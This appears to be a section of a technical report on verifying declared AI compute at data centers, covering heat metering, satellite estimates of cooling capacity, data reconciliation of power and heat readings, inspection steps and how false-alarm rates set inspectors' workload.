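Some heat leaves by air, even in halls with water cooling. Air that warms by 10 °C must flow at about 500 cubic meters a second to carry 6 MW. It moves through many vents and fans, so its flow is much harder to measure than the flow in a pipe. If a verifier estimated that air carries 5% of a 6 MW heat load when it carries 10%, the water reading would be 300 kW lower than expected.

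Weather has a small direct effect on the cooling load. A hall with 5,000 square meters of well-insulated roof and walls might gain or lose around 30 kW of heat when the outdoor temperature differs from the indoor temperature by 20 °C. The indirect effect can be much larger, because some operators cool their halls with outside air in cold weather, and the heat removed this way never enters the cooling water.

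Cooling towers get rid of heat mostly by evaporating water, which complicates any measurement made outdoors. If all 7.2 MW from the example site left this way, the towers would use about 3 kg of water a second, or 250 tonnes a day. The water bill can therefore serve as a cross-check, but only a rough one, because the share of heat that leaves by evaporation changes with the weather. A heat meter on the closed loop inside the building avoids this problem.

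The water also stores heat. If the loop in the example holds 200 tonnes and warms by 1 °C over an hour, it absorbs about 230 kW, which the meter would miss if the whole loop warmed evenly. Over a month, the same 1 °C change averages only 0.3 kW. Some sites keep large tanks of chilled water to save money when electricity is expensive. A 2,000-tonne tank with a 10 °C range could absorb the whole computing load for almost four hours, so the verifier would have to meter the tank as it would a battery.

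At 143 kg per second, the 200 tonnes of water take 23 minutes to go around the loop, so heat readings lag the electrical load by minutes or more. They can't be used to find the rhythm of training. Even if the pipes and metal smoothed the temperature over only about a minute, a temperature swing that repeats every second would shrink nearly 400-fold. The 1.2 MW swing from training would then change the water temperature by about 0.005 °C, far less than the 0.07 °C tolerance in Singapore's code.

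### What a verifier can learn from heat

The main advantage of this comparison is that it doesn't depend on the declared work. The verifier doesn't need to know the energy per operation, the batch sizes or the idle power, because the electricity meter and the cooling instruments measure the same energy.

The formula for the smallest reliable excess applies here too, with the heat meter's error in place of the prediction error. After correction for the average bias, the range that Butler and colleagues found corresponds to a standard deviation of about 2.2%, or 133 kW. Suppose the verifier is also uncertain by 120 kW about the heat that leaves by other routes. With the electricity meter's 50 kW, the smallest unmetered load it could rely on finding is

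$$3.98 \times \sqrt{133^2 + 120^2 + 50^2} \approx 740 \text{ kW}.$$

A hidden generator running 1,000 undeclared accelerators in the declared halls would almost certainly trigger the alarm, but one running 300 probably would not.

Measuring heat is less helpful for explaining the 300 kW excess in the example. If declared accelerators are doing undeclared work, electricity and heat will both be higher than predicted and will still agree. Agreement would suggest that the electricity meter is working, but only weakly, because 300 kW is 5% of the load, which is close to the error of an ordinary heat meter.

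A verifier also cannot use heat to tell training from inference or to count operations. A joule of electricity becomes a joule of heat whatever the chip is calculating, so a heat reading is as ambiguous as an energy total. The reading also misses undeclared machines with their own cooling, for example in a separate building, though a satellite may be able to photograph the fans or cooling towers those machines need.

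### Counting cooling equipment from above

The research group Epoch AI estimates the size of data centers from satellite pictures. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes a model fitted to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products, which predicts a unit's capacity from features such as the number and diameter of its fans. The power of the computing equipment is then

$$P_{\text{IT}} = \frac{\text{capacity per unit} \times \text{number of units}}{\text{cooling overhead}},$$

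where the overhead accounts for heat from power supplies and lighting. At a Google site in Omaha, Nebraska, researchers counted seven cooling towers with two 5.5-meter fans each, and the model gave 210.5 MW of cooling. The water flow in a permit document implies almost exactly the same figure.

Agreement is not usually this close. According to the specifications, the true capacity could be between half and twice the estimate, depending on how the operator runs the equipment. Epoch AI has not seen errors that large in practice. Where it had another figure to compare with, such as an estimate based on the number of chips, the model's estimates were 77% to 118% of that figure. Epoch AI gives an 80% chance that an estimate of computing power is within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. It tuned the model on some of the same reference data, so errors at new sites may be larger.

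If the errors follow a lognormal distribution, in which being too high or too low by the same factor is equally likely, the factor of 1.4 implies a standard deviation of about 0.26 in the logarithm. With the same false-alarm and detection rates as before, a verifier should raise an alarm when the estimate exceeds 1.8 times the declared capacity, and it can rely on finding a site only if the true capacity is

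$$e^{3.98 \times 0.26} \approx 2.8$$

times the declared one. For a site that declares 10 MW of accelerators, that means about 18,000 undeclared accelerators. A gap of this size has occurred in the other direction. According to 3DTested's *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity*, Epoch AI found only about 350 MW of cooling at a site that Musk had said was at the 1 GW scale.

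Pictures of the same site at different times are more informative, because the error in the estimated capacity of each unit mostly cancels. If a building with six identical cooling units gets two more of the same kind, its cooling capacity grows by a third, whatever the capacity of one unit.

The largest mistakes come from misidentifying equipment. Epoch AI mistook air-cooled condensers at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 GW, an unrealistic figure for a building of that size. Amazon's standard data centers have no obvious cooling fans outside, yet each can hold tens of thousands of chips. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* notes that water-cooled chillers are usually indoors, and that the small fans on air-cooled chillers can generally be distinguished only in images sharper than 30 cm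 per pixel.

Small sites are also easy to miss. Epoch AI estimates that its database covers 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, and says the many data centers below 100 MW could add up to a significant amount. The example facility would be one of them. Scher and Thiergart therefore prefer tracking chips through the supply chain to searching for secret data centers. Harack, Trager and colleagues write in *Verification for International AI Governance* that methods that need no cooperation from the other state can show only a broad outline of its investments in computing and power.

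### Signs that the cooling is running

Counting a data center's cooling units gives its cooling capacity but not how much of that capacity is in use. Spinning fans are some evidence of use. They can be visible in satellite images because a satellite records different colors at slightly different moments, which leaves colored fringes around moving blades. In August 2026, Epoch AI's *Satellite Explorer* classed a building on Huawei's Horinger campus in China as operational partly because some of its cooling-tower fans had these fringes.

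Thermal images can also show whether equipment is warm, and Epoch AI sometimes uses drone images to judge when a data center has started up. Converting these images into megawatts is much harder because the camera records surface temperatures, while most of the heat leaves in moving air that is nearly invisible to the camera. Satellite measurements are also hard to interpret because a new roof or parking lot can warm a site even when no chips are running. One study of NASA data found that the land surface at data center sites warmed by about 2 °C on average when the data centers began operating, but the blogger Masley disputes this result.

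### Reused heat, spare capacity and added heat

Heat reuse can distort the comparison if the verifier puts its heat meter in the wrong place. Suppose heat pumps raise the 6 MW of heat from the halls to the temperature a town's heating network needs, and deliver four units of heat for each unit of electricity they use. The network would receive 8 MW, of which 2 MW came from the pumps' own electricity. A verifier that metered only the network side might mistake that 2 MW for heat from 2,000 undeclared accelerators. A heat meter on the hall side of the pumps would measure only the 6 MW from the halls.

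Spare cooling capacity mainly affects estimates made by counting cooling units from above. Operators install extra units to keep the halls cool when one fails, so an honest site may have noticeably more cooling than it needs, but the spare units could also cool undeclared machines. A heat meter on the cooling loop shows how much capacity is in use, and inspectors can follow the pipes to see which rooms the loop serves.

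An operator might also blame surplus heat on something harmless, such as a gas boiler connected to the same loop. The verifier could meter the boiler's branch separately, or ask the operator to shut the boiler down for a few hours so that the stored heat clears. If the surplus remained, something else would have to be producing it. Electric heaters on a metered circuit are harder to notice because they raise electricity and heat equally. An operator could later replace them with accelerators of the same power without changing either total, so the verifier would need to meter the heaters' circuit separately and inspect what is connected to it.

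## Reading the discrepancies together and deciding what to do

The 300 kW excess in the example is too small to raise an alarm on its own. But the verifier may also have a heat reading, traffic counts and a record of how the building's power draw rises and falls, and can look for an explanation that fits all of them. Chemical engineers face a similar problem because flow meter readings for the material entering and leaving a plant rarely match exactly. They use a method called data reconciliation, which adjusts all the readings as little as possible until they balance, then tests whether the adjustments are too large to be ordinary errors.

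### Adjusting the readings until they balance

Tamhane and Mah (1985), in *Data Reconciliation and Gross Error Detection in Chemical Process Networks*, describe the standard version. If $y_i$ is a reading, $\sigma_i$ the standard deviation of its error and $x_i$ its adjusted value, the engineer chooses the adjusted values that minimize

$$\chi^2 = \sum_i \frac{(y_i - x_i)^2}{\sigma_i^2}$$

while satisfying every balance equation. Because of the division by $\sigma_i^2$, readings from precise instruments move less than readings from imprecise ones.

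Suppose the heat meter in the example gives 6.25 MW for the same halls. If there is no hidden work and no unmetered supply, the prediction, the electricity reading and the heat reading are three estimates of one quantity. The best common value is their weighted average:

$$x = \frac{6.00/0.15^2 + 6.30/0.05^2 + 6.25/0.15^2}{1/0.15^2 + 1/0.05^2 + 1/0.15^2} \approx 6.27 \text{ MW}.$$

| Estimate | Value | Adjustment | Contribution to $\chi^2$ |
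|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction from the declaration | 6.00 ± 0.15 MW | +0.27 MW | 3.2 |
| Electricity | 6.30 ± 0.05 MW | −0.03 MW | 0.4 |
| Heat | 6.25 ± 0.15 MW | +0.02 MW | Under 0.1 |

The total is 3.6. With ordinary errors, $\chi^2$ follows a chi-square distribution with two degrees of freedom (three estimates minus one common value). It would exceed 9.2 only 1% of the time but would be 3.6 or more about 16% of the time, so the three estimates are compatible.

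This test is equally sensitive to errors in every direction, while hidden work can only push electricity and heat above the prediction. A direct comparison is therefore better at finding hidden work. Electricity and heat differ by 0.3 standard errors, which is close agreement. Electricity exceeds the prediction by

$$\frac{6.30 - 6.00}{\sqrt{0.15^2 + 0.05^2}} \approx 1.9$$

standard errors, short of the 2.33 needed for a 1% false-alarm rate. Averaging in the heat reading hardly changes this, because the electricity meter is three times as precise and gets nine times the weight. If the prediction error were 0.05 MW, the excess would be 4.2 standard errors. The chi-square total would then be 18.4, which ordinary errors would produce about once in 10,000 comparisons.

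### Finding the faulty reading

A large total shows that the estimates conflict but not which one is wrong. Tamhane and Mah describe a simple way to look for the wrong one by leaving out one estimate at a time and recalculating the total. The next table shows the results for the example with the smaller prediction error.

| Estimate left out | $\chi^2$ | 1% threshold |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18.4 | 9.2 |
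| Heat | 18.0 | 6.6 |
| Electricity | 2.5 | 6.6 |
| Prediction | 0.1 | 6.6 |

Leaving out either the prediction or the electricity reading resolves the conflict, so the electricity meter could be faulty. The heat meter is too imprecise to rule this out. If its error were only 0.05 MW, the total without the electricity reading would be 12.5, and a wrong prediction would be the only remaining explanation. Heat meters that accurate are hard to find, so adding a second electricity meter on the same feed would be more practical.

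Engineers run into the same ambiguity. *Flow Fusion* (Sjulstad, Monteiro and Grimstad, 2024) describes a Norwegian oil field with three estimates of each well's output, one from a flow meter and two from computer models. In spring 2021, one of the models repeatedly estimated zero flow from a well that was producing. The statistical test identified the right well but flagged all three of its estimates, so the researchers needed additional rules to find the faulty one.

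They could then discard that estimate. A verifier can't discard its prediction when it disagrees with two sound instruments, because the disagreement may be evidence of hidden compute.

The method also assumes that the errors are independent. They are not if the verifier has used the electricity meter to correct a percentage bias in the heat meter. An electricity meter that reads 5% too high would then make the corrected heat reading 5% too high as well, so comparing the two would not reveal the fault.

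### Combining weak signs

Two readings that are only slightly unusual can be convincing together. An excess of at least 1.9 standard errors occurs by chance about 2.9% of the time. Suppose that network traffic in the same month is also heavier than in 97% of months of honest operation. If the two are independent, the chance of a pair at least this unusual depends on the product of the two probabilities, $k = 0.029 \times 0.03$:

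$$p = k\,(1 - \ln k) \approx 0.7\%.$$

Together, the two readings would raise an alarm at the 1% level, though neither would alone. They may not be independent here either, since a month with unusually high demand would increase both electricity use and traffic.

Running more tests also makes a false alarm more likely. Five independent tests, each with a 1% false-alarm rate, would flag an honest operator almost 5% of the time. The verifier could keep the overall rate at 1% by setting each test's rate to 0.2%, but this would raise the threshold for the energy excess from 0.37 to 0.46 MW.

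### What different patterns suggest

The combination of readings often says more about the cause than the size of any one discrepancy.

| Pattern | Possible violation | Possible innocent cause | Next check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity and heat both high | Undeclared work on metered machines | Smaller batches, higher idle power | Measure the energy of sampled jobs |
| Heat high, electricity normal | Machines on an unmetered supply | Heat meter error, boiler on the same loop | Trace cables and pipes |
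| Electricity high, heat normal | Machines with separate cooling | Electricity meter error, heat leaving by air | Add a second electricity meter |
| Energy normal, traffic like training | Training in place of declared inference | Prompts and answers handled by separate servers | Compare traffic with job logs |
| Energy normal, rhythm like training | Training in place of declared inference | Steady prompt processing, a power controller | Meter individual racks, check traffic |
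| Everything below the declaration | Declared jobs that never ran, or machines that bypass the meters | More efficient software | Re-run sampled jobs, inspect the supply |

The example fits the first row. Heat and electricity agree, so an unmetered generator is unlikely to explain the excess, and the verifier should first find out how much energy the declared work needs.

A reading 300 kW below the prediction, as in the last row, also needs an explanation, because declared jobs that never ran leave capacity for hidden work. This case is easy to overlook because a low reading looks like good news and the energy test never flags it.

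### Disguises that show up elsewhere

Network taps can still detect hidden work when the energy total matches the declared work. In the A100 experiment by Kimpson and colleagues, runs with hidden work equal to 19–41% of the chip's capacity passed the energy test. A heat meter would not have helped, because the heat a chip gives off depends on the electricity it uses. But if the hidden work were ordinary training on many servers, the exchange of gradients would be visible in the network traffic. Re-execution could also show that the declared work needed less energy than the operator implied.

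Disguises that flatten or scramble the power rhythm also leave the gradient traffic in place. The most effective disguise in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* varied the amount of work in each iteration. Gargiulo and Kulp did not test this disguise at the chip's cable, so it is unclear whether a probe there would catch it.

Training that communicates rarely is a harder case because it both reduces the traffic and weakens the building's power rhythm. Two checks that each catch 90% of hidden runs would together catch 99% if they failed independently, but only 90% if the same disguise defeats both. The verifier would have to rely more here on probes at the chips and on checks of what the traffic contains. None of the studies described so far tested a disguise against outside readings of power, traffic and heat together.

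Some violations may leave no detectable physical trace. For example, a small amount of unreported inference with the declared model would fall within the margin of error for energy, and every other instrument would give normal readings.

Instruments in a declared data center cannot detect a separate, undeclared site. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) notes that 10,000 H100-class chips draw about 10 MW, which looks like many other loads to an electricity company. Gradient traffic stays on the site's internal network, where outside monitors would miss it, and an operator can generate its own power instead of buying it. Electricity records and aerial pictures complement each other, since a site that looks like an ordinary building may draw an unusual amount of power.

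### From an alarm to an inspection

An alarm should start an investigation, not settle it. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* compares an alarm to an anomaly in nuclear safeguards, which leads inspectors to follow set procedures but may have a legitimate cause, such as a mistake or a necessary change of plan.

Cankaya says the parties should agree on those procedures in advance, because a mismatch alone doesn't show whether cheating, a software bug or a random hardware error caused it. The agreement deters less if an operator can blame every mismatch on a malfunction, and it soon collapses if the verifier treats every malfunction as a violation. Cankaya wants a procedure that always ends in a finding of either technical error or malice. An energy reading may not support such a finding, because an excess of 1.9 standard errors can remain unexplained even after an honest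 investigation.

The easiest first step is to check the instruments. The verifier can compare the hall meters with the grid meter, look for broken seals and run a positive control on any monitor that uses a classifier or signature. It should also secure the job logs and traffic hashes before it contacts the operator, because the operator can stop hidden work as soon as it knows about the alarm.

Next, the verifier asks the operator for an explanation. Baker and colleagues point to the permanent commissions of experts that have handled such questions in arms control. An explanation is useful if the verifier can test it. If the operator blames smaller batches for the extra 300 kW, the job log should show them, and the affected jobs should need more energy when the verifier runs them again.

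In the example, re-running sampled work can show whether the declared jobs explain the excess. If they need 2.15 pJ per operation instead of 2 pJ, the prediction rises by 300 kW and the excess disappears. If they need 2 ± 0.05 pJ, the prediction error is about 100 kW. The excess is then 2.7 standard errors, which exceeds the 1% threshold, provided the verifier has also measured the idle power on site.

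The verifier would then have to find where the power goes. Hidden work that uses 300 kW above idle could occupy 375 accelerators, or about 12 racks. A full rack of idle accelerators should draw 6.4 kW, while a busy one draws 32 kW, so the verifier could easily find the racks with temporary meters. If the operator spread the same power over all 5,000 accelerators that should be idle, each rack would draw only 1.9 kW more than expected, and the verifier would need better measurements of idle power.

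Undeclared hardware calls for a physical inspection. MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026) describes inspections ranging from a visual check to X-rays and destructive teardowns. Inspectors could check most of a site superficially, but opening a server interrupts its work. If 3% of the 1,250 servers contained undeclared hardware, inspectors would have to open 99 at random for a 95% chance of finding at least one, assuming they never overlooked it. Opening servers would not reveal undeclared software on declared chips, so inspectors would still need the logs.

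Baker and colleagues describe further steps for cases that remain ambiguous:

- **A focused investigation.** The verifier samples more jobs, chips or employees in the suspicious part of the site. The cost gives operators a reason to keep careful records.
- **More intrusive checks.** Tests reveal more information than usual, and more people may examine the declarations, starting with the operator's own staff. In the end, the verifier may read the operator's code, which sacrifices confidentiality.
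- **A precautionary pause.** The operator switches off some or all of its chips during the investigation.
- **A partial penalty.** The enforcing parties apply part of a penalty, or apply it with some probability, to deter an operator that relies on many ambiguous violations.

Pausing the example's 10,000 accelerators for a week would cost $3.4 million at $2 per chip-hour, the rental price Baker and colleagues use for an H100. Partial penalties risk punishing honest operators, who will sometimes have ambiguous readings too. These penalties are easier to justify when discrepancies recur and the operator has had a fair chance to explain them.

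### How false alarms determine the inspectors' workload

Continuous monitoring produces far more alarms than a monthly energy comparison. If each of $N$ monitors raises $f$ false alarms a day and each alarm takes $t$ hours to resolve, the inspectors' daily workload is

$$W = N f t.$$

The table applies this to the 313 racks in the example, assuming each alarm takes two hours. The rates come from a single GPU or a simulated facility, so the table shows only what would happen if rack monitors performed the same way.

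| Monitor and alarm rule | False-alarm rate | Alarms per day | Inspector-hours per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier on a chip that is decoding | 3 in just under half an hour | 47,000 | 95,000 |
| Signature check on an idle chip | 1 in 8.35 hours | 900 | 1,800 |
| Rhythm tracker, each five-minute window | 1% of windows | 900 | 1,800 |
| Rhythm tracker, evidence added up over a day | 0.1% a day | 0.3 | 0.6 |

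With either of the middle two rows, one medium-sized facility would need about 225 inspectors working eight-hour days. Adding up the evidence over a day reduces the work to less than an hour. The one-day delay matters little, because even the whole facility at full capacity would need almost four months to reach $10^{26}$ operations.

The classifier's measured rate of 6.3 alarms an hour is highly uncertain because it comes from so little recording. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* gives an upper limit of 16.3 an hour. A pilot program would have to record honest operation for much longer before anyone could decide how many inspectors to hire.

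Inspectors can also save work by looking at where the alarms occur. With the rhythm tracker's five-minute windows, each rack would raise about three alarms a day by chance. If a training run were hidden in ten racks and the tracker caught nearly every window of it, each of those racks would raise almost 290 a day. Inspectors could ignore isolated alarms and visit only the racks with far more alarms than most. If hundreds of racks raise alarms within minutes of a software update, one investigation may be enough for all of them. The verifier should still check a few racks separately, in case the operator timed hidden work to coincide with the update.

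### Protecting the operator's secrets

Operators can reasonably object that detailed readings might reveal trade secrets. Besides the risk from magnetic emissions, Kimpson and colleagues note that researchers have recovered details of AI models from the traffic between a chip and its memory. A competitor could use even an hourly electricity record to see when demand for a service rises.

One remedy is to collect coarser readings. A monthly energy comparison needs only a total. A hall meter read twice a second to detect the training rhythm collects 5.2 million readings a month, while a probe that takes 200,000 samples a second collects about 520 billion from a single chip. Combining many chips in one reading also hides details of individual jobs, though less so when thousands of chips train in step. The verifier would lose the signature check and the classifiers that work at the chip's cable,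 because a hall meter cannot support them.

Another remedy is to analyze detailed readings inside a sealed device at the facility. The device could calculate a score and compare it with the threshold without releasing the original trace. Cankaya similarly proposes that the sensors that monitor for hidden radio and sound signals send the verifier only an alarm. Baker and colleagues suggest that the operator physically restrict how much data a monitoring device can send and check that the content is what the parties agreed on.

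Each side would worry about the other tampering with the device. Cankaya's general solution is to avoid relying on any chip that both sides must trust. Here, each side could connect its own device to the same probe, and they could compare the results. The verifier would investigate any difference.

Releasing only a verdict reveals very little. One yes-or-no answer per rack per day comes to 313 bits a day, or about 1.2 kilobytes a month, so even a device that secretly encoded data in its verdicts could not leak a model's 140 GB of weights. But a bare verdict doesn't help the verifier find the cause of an alarm or notice that a monitor has stopped working. The parties could agree to release more after an alarm, starting with the score and then, if necessary, letting inspectors view the original trace on site under supervision. The device would have to give the verifier a hash of each trace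 when it was recorded, so that the operator could not replace the trace later without being detected.

Under such rules, every false alarm takes up the operator's time and exposes some of its confidential information. At 900 alarms a day, inspectors would soon see traces from every rack in the building. The operator therefore has its own reasons to want a low false-alarm rate and to help the verifier predict accurately.
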